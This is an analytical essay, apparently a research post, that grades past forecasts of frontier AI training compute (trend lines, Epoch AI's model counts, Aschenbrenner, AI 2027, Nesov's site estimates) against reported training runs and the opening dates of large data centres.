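Solving for t gives the date when the trend line reaches any compute threshold. The line reaches 10^26 FLOP after 1.02 years, in March 2024, and 10^27 FLOP after 2.53 years, in late September 2025.

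Nobody could have made exactly this forecast in March 2023, because the 4.6-fold rate comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and GPT-4's training compute was secret until it leaked in July 2023. A forecaster at the time would more likely have used the fourfold rate that Epoch published in 2022, which moves the two dates to April 2024 and December 2025.

The baseline can also forecast size, by giving the compute of the largest run on any date:

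| Date | Trend (FLOP) | Largest reported run (FLOP) | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 1.3 times too large |
| End of January 2025 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 7.5 times too large |
| 17 February 2025 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok 3) | 13 per cent too small |
| July 2025 | 7.3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 1.5 times too large |
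| September 2026 | 4.2 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra) | 4.7 times too large |

The trend was eleven months early for 10^26 FLOP, yet the model that crossed the threshold was slightly larger than the trend implied. Both are possible because the trend is a smooth line and the record rises in steps. Grok 3 raised the record from 5.0 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in one day, so it crossed every threshold between those two figures on the same date. The trend crossed them one by one over more than a year:

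| Threshold (FLOP) | Date on the trend | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | November 2023 | 15 months early |
| 10^26 | March 2024 | 11 months early |
| 2 × 10^26 | September 2024 | 5 months early |
| 3 × 10^26 | December 2024 | 2 months early |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | March 2025 | 1 month late |

The same forecast would look excellent if the Biden administration had set its reporting threshold at 3 × 10^26. A trend line drawn through record-setting models tends to cross the thresholds between them too early, because the actual record stays flat until the next big model comes out. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the line takes about seventeen months to rise ninefold. Even if two successive records a factor of nine apart lay exactly on the line, it would cross a threshold chosen at random between them on a logarithmic scale nearly nine months early on average.

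Astra was well below the trend, so the position of the threshold does not explain the miss at 10^27. The trend had reached Astra's size by the end of August 2025, a year before OpenAI released the model. Errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain the whole gap either. If GPT-4 had used half as much compute as analysts think, the trend's dates would be about five and a half months later, but its figure for September 2026 would still be more than twice Astra's.

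Hardware capable of a training run above 10^27 FLOP existed soon after the date projected from the trend. By Lee's December 2025 figures, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could have completed such a run in a little over two months.

### Other starting points and growth rates

The choice of starting model can move the forecast by more than a year. These dates all assume growth of 4.6-fold a year:

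| Starting point | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's release, May 2020 | March 2024 | September 2025 |
| End of GPT-4's training, August 2022 | August 2023 | February 2025 |
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | March 2024 | September 2025 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra's release, December 2023 | May 2024 | November 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 405B's release, July 2024 | March 2025 | September 2026 |
| Grok 3's release, February 2025 | Already passed | August 2025 |

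Projecting from GPT-3 or from GPT-4 gives the same months because compute grew almost exactly 4.6-fold a year between their releases. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training instead moves each projected date seven months earlier, but the date to compare it with is then the end of Grok 3's training. Grok 3 finished training between August 2024, when xAI launched its Colossus cluster, and the model's release in February 2025. By this measure, the trend predicted 10^26 FLOP twelve to eighteen months too early.

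Projecting from Llama 3.1 405B gives by far the most accurate dates. A projection made from it in July 2024 would have been less than a month late for 10^26 FLOP, and its date for 10^27 passed less than three months ago. But there was no good reason to prefer Llama as a measure of the frontier, since Gemini 1.0 Ultra had used more compute seven months earlier. Llama was almost a year behind the trend from GPT-4, so projections from it happened to allow for the delay that followed.

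The August 2024 study of limits to scaling shows the same effect over a longer period. At fourfold annual growth, a forecast starting from Llama reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP around September 2030, in line with Epoch's projection. A forecast starting from GPT-4's release reaches that level in October 2029.

The choice of growth rate makes less difference to forecasts for nearby thresholds. If training compute grew four- or fivefold a year from GPT-4's release, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in March or April 2024 and 10^27 between August and December 2025. By September 2026, however, the two rates give forecasts of 2.6 × 10^27 and 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about three to six times Astra's training compute.

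The 3.3-fold annual rate that includes the AlphaGo systems comes closer. It projects 10^27 FLOP in June 2026 and 1.3 × 10^27 in September, about one and a half times the estimate for Astra. But it gives only 2.1 × 10^26 for February 2025, less than half the estimate for Grok 3. No constant rate from GPT-4 fits both models well, because growth was about fivefold a year up to Grok 3 and much slower afterwards.

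Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still reports fivefold annual growth since 2020. That figure is the trend among the five largest models over six years, so a recent slowdown at the top changes it only gradually. Between record models, growth was 4.7-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 3 and 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to Astra. A late-2026 forecast of the next record should therefore give some weight to the slower recent growth, although two models are too few to establish a new trend.

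### Epoch's forecast of how many models would pass 10^26

Regulators who set a compute threshold need to know how many models will exceed it, as well as when the first one will. On 30 May 2025, Epoch AI published a median forecast of about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The forecast has six inputs. Three of them determine the largest training run in each year:

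- the cost of buying the hardware for the largest run
- the speed that each dollar of hardware provides
- the length of the run

At the start of 2025, Epoch put the hardware cost at about $3 billion. An H100 cost between $24,000 and $48,000 including networking and servers, so at $36,000 each, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. Running for 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, they would perform 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about three-quarters of the estimate for Grok 3. Epoch then assumed that each year spending would grow about threefold, speed per dollar would grow 1.3-fold, and runs would get 13 per cent longer. Together, these rates roughly reproduce the 4.6-fold trend.

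The other inputs convert the largest run into a number of models:

- the total number of notable models released each year
- the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute
- the way compute has historically varied across all notable models

Epoch adjusted the historical distribution of models to produce the chosen number near the frontier. It then sampled models from the adjusted distribution for each year and counted those above the threshold. The historical distribution isn't very stable, and using the one from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

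Epoch also built a conservative and an aggressive scenario by changing three of the inputs:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
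| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

On 24 March 2025, Epoch polled 13 of its staff about two of these inputs. They gave a median and an 80 per cent range for spending on the largest run in 2028 and for the number of models near the frontier in 2027. The paths that Epoch chose roughly matched the staff's average answers, but this gives little independent support, since the respondents worked for the organisation that had measured the trends. For the aggressive scenario, Epoch set the number of models near the frontier to be consistent with an earlier staff poll, from July 2024, in which the average 90th-percentile forecast was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

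Electricity supply also limited the scenarios. Epoch's first version had the largest training run in 2030 using $300 billion of hardware in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch cut both figures because all the training runs together would have needed more electricity than it thought companies could obtain.

Epoch tested the method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and forecasting the number of new models in 2024. The forecasts were off by an average of five models across four thresholds, and by 8.5 when the method used data only up to 2019. The tests extrapolated total training compute directly, without the assumptions about spending and hardware, so they covered only part of the method.

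### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning had published their forecast five weeks earlier, on 25 April. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90 per cent intervals).

They first projected the industry's total training compute for each year, then divided it among models of different sizes based on how developers had divided their compute in the past. Epoch instead began with the largest run and placed other models in relation to it.

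The difference matters if companies stop increasing their largest runs. In Epoch's method, if the largest run is smaller, the whole distribution moves down and fewer models pass a fixed threshold. If total training compute is fixed instead, a company that gives up one run of 10^27 FLOP can do five of 2 × 10^26, so the number of models above 10^26 goes up. The second result is plausible only if the company uses the spare compute to train other large models, and it might instead use it for experiments or for serving customers.

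Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. They expected 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of that run, with little change between 2025 and 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would grow faster each year.

Epoch projected more models above 10^26 FLOP than Kumar and Manning did. Its median forecast was 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. Interpolating gives around 140 to 160 by the end of 2028, which is near or above the top of Kumar and Manning's interval, even though Epoch counted only notable models.

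### How the counts compare with reported models

Between one and four models were known to exceed 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026, well below Epoch's median forecast of ten. Four models released before then have at least one published estimate above the threshold: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Only Grok 3 and Grok 4 have estimates well above it and no conflicting lower estimate. These two may count as one model, because Epoch counts separate training runs and Musk has said they share a base model.

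The forecast for the start of 2027 comes due in less than a month. With Astra, the known count is between two and five. If Vladimir Nesov's guesses in his reply to backslashN are right, a few Claude models also count, although Anthropic has said that most of those it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Even with several undisclosed models from other companies, the total would probably be closer to the conservative scenario's 10 than to the median of 30.

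Much of the difference comes from the size of the largest run. At 4.6-fold growth from Grok 3, the record would have reached 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, and a model with a fiftieth of that compute would have come close to the 10^26 threshold. The real record is about 9 × 10^26, so a model must have used roughly a ninth of the record to pass, and few models outside the group near the frontier can qualify. Epoch's median path implies about six or seven models in that group in 2025 and seven in 2026. With the true size of the largest runs, Epoch's assumptions would have given at most about 14 models by the end of 2026.

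The largest run was smaller partly because OpenAI used less hardware for it than Epoch's spending path implied. That path, threefold annual growth from $3 billion, reaches about $12 billion by the spring of 2026. At the price Epoch used for Grace Blackwell servers, $3 million for 72 GPUs, the 100,000 or so GPUs behind Astra would have cost about $4 billion. Yet total spending on compute was rising at least as fast as Epoch had assumed for the largest cluster. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that total spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, where it had reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter.

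Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP has held up better. Epoch's mid-2025 list had 33 disclosed models at or above that level, released over about 27 months, or about 15 a year. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take 20 new models a year, a modest increase. Reaching 306 would take 78 a year. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP count toward this forecast, so the slow growth of the largest runs affects it less.

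The forecast for 10^26 looks harder to meet. With five models known in December 2026, developers would have to add about 19 a year to reach the bottom of the interval. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since two years remain and the count probably misses some models.

### Models with undisclosed compute

Epoch's forecast covers only models that would appear in its database with a compute estimate. If a developer releases a huge model but discloses too little to estimate its compute, the model isn't counted, and the forecast can look too high. In 2023, Epoch had compute estimates for only 44 of 70 notable models that involved a new training run.

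Epoch argued that including models without compute estimates would make little difference by 2030. The number of models with estimates had grown faster than the total, and extending both trends gives 140 models with estimates out of 155 in that year. But the models without estimates may be concentrated near the frontier, where companies have the strongest commercial reasons for secrecy. The gap could then be large above 10^26 FLOP even if it is small across the whole database.

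Epoch AI keeps separate lists of models that probably exceed a compute threshold but lack a reliable estimate. Its *Large-Scale AI Models* gives Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora as examples of models that a count based only on known compute would miss. There are therefore two totals, a lower one that counts only models with estimates and a higher one that adds the suspected models, so a forecast may match one but not the other.

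Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* used public leaderboards to find models that might have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Researchers looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three known to have used that much compute: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. They also searched two leaderboards devoted to Chinese models. This method can find large models from little-known developers, but it has the same weaknesses as Epoch's benchmark-based estimates of compute.

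The rules for counting models add further uncertainty. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. European guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. As post-training uses more compute, more variants will count as new models under the European guidelines without raising Epoch's count.

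## Forecasts built from chips, power and buildings

Some forecasters, rather than extending a trend, estimated how many chips a company would have, how much electricity a site could supply and when its buildings would be ready, then worked out the largest training run this would allow. Four prominent forecasts of this kind date from 2024 and 2025. They were more accurate about data centres, which mostly opened within a few months of the expected dates, than about training runs, most of which turned out smaller than the hardware allowed.

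### What 100,000 H100s can do

In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At 35 per cent utilisation they perform 3.5 × 10^19 per second, or 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP a day:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 7 days |
| 10^26 | 33 days |
| 10^27 | 334 days, or 11 months |
| 10^28 | 9 years |

Training times depend on utilisation, which changed quickly. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports that better software alone raised H100 utilisation from 34 to 54 per cent during 2024, on a benchmark that trains a copy of GPT-3. At 54 per cent utilisation, 10^27 FLOP would take seven months. With 8-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation, it would take five and a half months.

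Eleven months is probably too long for one run, because chips and algorithms improve while it is under way. Epoch AI estimated that the longest sensible run lasts 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. A short calculation reproduces the central figure. Epoch assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year, which together make a 4.05-fold improvement. To finish on a given date, a run of T years must start T years earlier, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of 4.05^T. What the run achieves is therefore proportional to:

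T ÷ 4.05^T

This is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer that started earlier would lose more from outdated methods than it gained from the extra time.

In 8.6 months, 100,000 H100s perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of that size could easily pass 10^26 FLOP, but it could reach 10^27 in a reasonable time only with 8-bit arithmetic or unusually high utilisation.

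### SemiAnalysis on the first 100,000-chip clusters

In their June 2024 article on such clusters, Patel and Nishball wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI, Meta and others were racing to build them. They blamed the slow progress since GPT-4 on the lack of a much larger run, and expected the new clusters to change that. Servers alone would cost more than $4 billion per cluster, and electricity about $124 million a year, so the price of power mattered far less than finding a site that could deliver 150 megawatts. SemiAnalysis was tracking more than 15 projects with that much capacity.

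The chips had to be close together because fast long-distance links were expensive. Optical parts with a reach of up to about two kilometres could cost 2.5 times as much as those limited to 50 metres, and longer-reach parts cost at least ten times as much. Builders therefore grouped chips into "islands", with fast connections within each island and slower ones between islands.

Failures were another problem. Even if each network link lasted five years on average, a new 100,000-chip cluster would have its first link failure after about 26 minutes. If a developer saved the model every 100 steps and each step took two seconds, a failure just before the next save would waste 229 GPU-days of work. At 55 failures a day, the cluster could lose up to an eighth of its work, not counting restart time. Copying the lost data from other chips' memory would reduce the waste to about four GPU-days per failure,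 and Patel and Nishball wrote that most leading labs already did this.

Eight months after the article appeared, xAI released Grok 3, which had trained on a cluster of this kind. Its training used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about three-quarters of the 6 × 10^26 that Patel and Nishball calculated for a 100-day run in 8-bit arithmetic. Their calculation was one of the best guides to the next record made in 2024, although they presented it as what such a cluster could do and gave no date for a run.

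By September 2024 Patel and colleagues had reported that clusters of more than 300,000 GPUs were planned for 2025. Whether that happened depends on the unit. At least two sites passed 300,000 H100-equivalents during 2025. But a SemiAnalysis article from that year, quoted in OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*, still described Colossus 1, with about 230,000 GPUs, as the largest single working cluster outside Google.

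### Aschenbrenner's table

Also in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the path to superhuman AI. Its hardware chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, forecasts the size of the largest training cluster at two-year intervals through 2030. The last column gives the largest single site in data Epoch AI published in June 2026.

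| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 (September 2024) |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | 1.1 million (expected July 2026) |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 3.7 million (planned for January 2028) |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | |

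Aschenbrenner started with the roughly 25,000 A100s reportedly used for GPT-4 and treated an H100 as two to three times as fast as an A100, which gives about 10,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that training compute would keep growing by half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. He allowed one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent throughout.

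Aschenbrenner's forecasts of site size for 2024 and 2026 were very good. The largest site Epoch AI had observed by the end of May 2026 had 760,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch expected Colossus 2 to pass a million in July. In November, Epoch's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest, ahead of sites due to reach about a million in October and November. Aschenbrenner had cited a rumour that a cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents was being built in Kuwait. Epoch's June list has no site there, but he was right about the scale.

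The forecast is less accurate if it refers to clusters that developers used for a single training run. The roughly 100,000 GPUs used to train GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of his figure for 2026.

He gave no dates for individual runs, but his growth rate can be used to project them. Training compute would rise from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2022 to 3.7 × 10^26 by February 2025, about a fifth less than Grok 3's. It would pass 10^27 in December 2025, at least eleven months too early. By Astra's release it would reach 2.2 × 10^27, about two and a half times the estimate for that model. The true overestimate is somewhat smaller, because OpenAI finished training Astra before its release, and the projection for that earlier date is lower.

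Aschenbrenner thought that electricity, land, permits and construction limited the largest clusters more than willingness to spend did. Running the 100-gigawatt cluster he projected for 2030 for a year would take 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of US electricity production. He argued that natural gas could supply it. That would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months at three wells each per month. Building enough turbines would be harder and would cost about $100 billion.

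So far, power has grown more slowly than the forecast in the table. Epoch found that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about fivefold in two years. Aschenbrenner forecast a tenfold rise over the same length of time because he did not allow for chips doing more computing per watt.

### The training runs in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it automates AI research. By late 2025, OpenBrain has trained its latest public model, Agent-0, with 10^27 FLOP, and new data centres will soon let it train a model with 10^28. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the scenario.

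Dean estimated the world's stock of AI chips, the leading company's share of them, and the share of its chips that the company would use for training:

training compute = world's H100-equivalents × company's share × share used for training × speed × utilisation × time

For Agent-1, the model after Agent-0, Dean multiplied 18 million H100-equivalents by 9 per cent and then by 40 per cent, which gives 648,000. These would perform 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP over seven months at 30 per cent utilisation. He rounded this to 4 × 10^27.

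| Model | Training period | Forecast (FLOP) | Largest reported run | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok 3) | 2.2 times too large |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 8 times too large |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra, so far) | 22 times too large, provisionally |

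The forecast of a 10^27 run was at least 18 months early if counted from the end of Agent-0's training, and at least 11 months early if counted from late 2025, when the model is public in the scenario.

The schedule for Agent-0 was physically possible, though only just. xAI had 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 by September 2024 and 200,000 by mid-February 2025. If it had trained one model on all of them from the start of October to the end of May, at 35 per cent utilisation, the run would have reached 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. xAI would have had to use the largest AI site in the world for nothing else during those eight months, and it released Grok 3 about halfway through that period.

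Dean's hardware estimates were accurate. He expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading company to use an average of one million during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, or an average of about 900,000 if growth was steady. He forecast that the leading company would have about 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

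That leaves the share of chips used for a single model as the main source of error. Dean had marked this as the weakest part of the forecast. He called his sections on chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed" and the section on how companies would use their chips a best guess.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reached a similar conclusion ten months later in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no run had used more compute than GPT-4.5's, but they stressed that companies' secrecy made a larger one hard to rule out.

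Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI progress as a whole was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, giving each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting every prediction equally raises the average to 75 per cent and the median to 84. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, this increase suggests that the compute forecasts held up better than most of the others. Lifland and Kokotajlo also said they now expected growth in training compute to slow.

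### Nesov's counts of buildings

Vladimir Nesov based his estimates on individual sites. In late 2024, Amazon announced a cluster of its own Trainium 2 chips for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Nesov calculated that 400,000 of these chips would match about 250,000 H100s. To check whether the site could hold that many, he used a SemiAnalysis report of seven 65-megawatt buildings in the northern part of the site, enough to power about 600,000 Trainium 2 chips.

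Anthropic had said the cluster would have more than five times the computing power used to train its current models. Nesov inferred that the company had used about 50,000 H100s. Two to four months on those would give 1 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the same time at New Carlisle would give 5 × 10^26 to 10^27. He expected models of that size in mid to late 2025.

He was right about the New Carlisle site, which Epoch estimates had 300,000 H100-equivalents by 23 June 2025, but there is no sign of the models he predicted. By Nesov's latest figures, revised in December 2026, Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make his forecast for 2025 seven to thirteen times too high.

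His estimate for OpenAI's hardware may also have been high. He relied on a SemiAnalysis claim that three buildings near Phoenix held about 100,000 H100s, and thought they had opened around May 2024. He used Google Street View to check that a fourth building still had no walls that September. Epoch puts Microsoft's site at Goodyear, in the same area, at 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025. Epoch's figures for sites below the record can easily be off by a factor of 1.5 or by six months, so the two estimates conflict less than they appear to.

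Nesov also considered whether a run had to fit on one site. Google had already trained Gemini 1.0 across several data centres. In a split run, each site must send the others its proposed changes to the model after every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would mean sending 1.6 terabytes about every six seconds, which a single optical fibre could carry. He estimated that a system of 500,000 Blackwell chips would need links with about 25 times that capacity, and that developers might have to lay new cables. A single site's capacity is therefore a practical limit on run size, but companies can exceed it.

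In the spring of 2025 Nesov compared his figures with those in *AI 2027*. He objected that computing power would grow less smoothly than the scenario's chart suggested, because companies would build one set of sites around Blackwell and then wait for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. He put the ceiling for late 2026 at 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, on two gigawatts of Blackwell chips. Astra used less than a tenth of that, so his ceiling was correct but too high to help much in predicting the record.

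Nesov expected OpenAI's one-gigawatt Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, to have about 400,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That would be enough to train a model with 4 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI might finish such a model in early 2027. This forecast is still open.

At the end of 2024 he expected companies to build systems in 2026 and 2027 that could train models with 5 × 10^28 FLOP. During 2025 he became more cautious about later sites and concluded that even five-gigawatt training systems were unlikely before the end of 2028.

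### Which forecasts needed newer chips

The H100 calculation separates runs that developers could have done on existing chips from those that had to wait for Blackwell or Rubin. The table gives the number of H100s needed to finish each run in 8.6 months, in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation:

| Forecast run | FLOP | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball's 100-day run | 6 × 10^26 | 77,000 |
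| Agent-0, or the top of Nesov's range for Anthropic | 10^27 | 128,000 |
| Aschenbrenner's trend in September 2026 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 280,000 |
| Agent-1 | 4 × 10^27 | 510,000 |
| Nesov's run at Abilene | 4 to 8 × 10^27 | 510,000 to 1 million |
| Agent-2 | 2 × 10^28 | 2.6 million |

The largest H100 cluster, at Colossus 1, had about 200,000 chips. That is enough for the runs in the first two rows, and for Aschenbrenner's if it used 8-bit arithmetic. The other runs would not fit even with 8-bit arithmetic, so they needed either a much larger H100 cluster than anyone built or a newer chip.

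Newer chips make such runs easier mainly because fewer of them have to work together. According to Dean's figures, a Blackwell GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but needs 1.7 times the power. Training Agent-1 would therefore take about 200,000 Blackwell GPUs instead of 510,000 H100s, and about a third less electricity.

In their August 2025 comparison of the two generations for SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody was yet using GB200, the Grace Blackwell system that connects 72 GPUs in a rack, for frontier-scale training, because it was unreliable and its software was immature. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts training Agent-1 in July 2025, a month before that article appeared. Even with enough Blackwell chips, a real company would probably have had to start later.

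### When the large sites opened

The table compares the schedules for four sites with Epoch's estimates of when their chips were running. The last column gives the earliest date each site could have finished a run of 10^27 FLOP. These dates assume that, once the site had reached the capacity in brackets, its owner used every chip to train one model in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation.

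| Site | Schedule | Estimated capacity (H100-equivalents) | Earliest finish for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 24 months to build | 100,000 by September 2024, 200,000 by February 2025 | August 2025 (200,000) |
| New Carlisle | In use during 2025 | 300,000 by June 2025, 690,000 by March 2026 | October 2025 (300,000) |
| Colossus 2 | First chips soon after July 2025 | 280,000 by October 2025, 560,000 by April 2026 | February 2026 (280,000) |
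| Abilene | First buildings by mid-2025, full site by mid-2026 | 130,000 by September 2025, 250,000 by December 2025, 510,000 by May 2026 | May 2026 (250,000) |

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, compared with an original estimate of 24 months. The local grid could not supply enough power, so xAI ran the site on mobile generators, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. xAI also says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. Epoch dates the two stages 168 days apart, though each date could be off by three months.

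*Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, July 2025) reported that xAI was training Grok on 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s. Counting each GB200 as 2.5 H100s gives 275,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's estimate of 280,000 for Colossus 1 that month.

Colossus 2 was slightly late. Musk said in July 2025 that its first chips would go online within a few weeks. Epoch found no chips running there on 8 September, but the equivalent of 280,000 H100s running by 19 October.

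Abilene was late by a few months. Crusoe, the company building the site, said in March 2025 that the first two buildings would have power in the first half of the year and the rest by mid-2026. Epoch found no chips running there in late June 2025 and 130,000 H100-equivalents by late September. In June 2026, Epoch expected the site to reach its full one million H100-equivalents in November. Part of the gap may be the time it takes to get the chips running after the power is connected.

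### The single-site record

In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, almost exactly the rate Aschenbrenner had assumed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an earlier dataset, gave a doubling time of nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year.

For most sites, Epoch estimates power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then converts it to computing capacity using the efficiency of the chips the owner has probably installed. For Colossus 1 and 2, it used disclosed chip counts. The trend is based on only ten past records, held at different times by Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. When Epoch randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold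 a year.

Epoch expected no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Sites of 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100-equivalents should then bring the record size back towards the trend by January 2028. If the trend continued at 3.3-fold a year, it would reach Aschenbrenner's ten million in mid-2028.

The pause matters for forecasts of 10^28 FLOP training runs. AI 2027 has OpenBrain about to gain the capacity for such a run at the end of 2025, when the largest real site would have needed almost two years to complete one. Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would need ten months. The site with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, planned for November 2027, could do it in about three months, so the first practical date for a single-site run would be early 2028. A company that linked several sites could complete one earlier, but all of OpenAI's chips together at the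 end of 2025 would have taken more than six months.

### Late sites and later runs

Some sites opened a few months late, but training runs fell much further behind. By August 2025, xAI could have completed a 10^27 FLOP training run on chips that had been working at Colossus 1 since February. Sixteen months later, no public estimate puts any run clearly above that threshold. The largest site grew about elevenfold from September 2024 to July 2026, counting Epoch's projection for Colossus 2. The largest reported run only doubled between Grok 3 and Astra.

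These comparisons overstate what developers could do in practice. Epoch warns that a data centre's owner may divide its chips among several jobs or customers, so the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster. New hardware also needs testing, and the problems with GB200 would have slowed any attempt to train on a whole Blackwell site in 2025. Neither difficulty explains why nobody reported a 10^27 run on the H100s at Colossus 1.

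Construction affected OpenAI's timing more. According to Epoch, Abilene first had about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in late December 2025. Astra's run would take about 104 days on that many chips, so OpenAI probably couldn't have finished it there before April 2026. If every building had opened on Crusoe's schedule, the run might have started about three months sooner. Astra would then have been released in June instead of September, still half a year after Agent-0 was supposed to be public.

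## The hundredfold GPT-5 that was expected

Many people expected OpenAI to train GPT-5 with about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-4, or 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the expected figure was roughly 42 times the actual one. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

### Where the hundredfold figure came from

OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The individual steps varied:

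| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the model before | Months since the model before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1 to 2 × 10^21 | 55 to 110 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 150 to 300 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 70 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^25 | 2.4 | 29 |

Training compute grew by an average of 105-fold at each of the three steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so the rule of thumb fit the past fairly well. But each step took about twice as long as the one before. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, compute grew 4.6-fold a year. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes three years, which would have put a hundredfold GPT-5 in March 2026.

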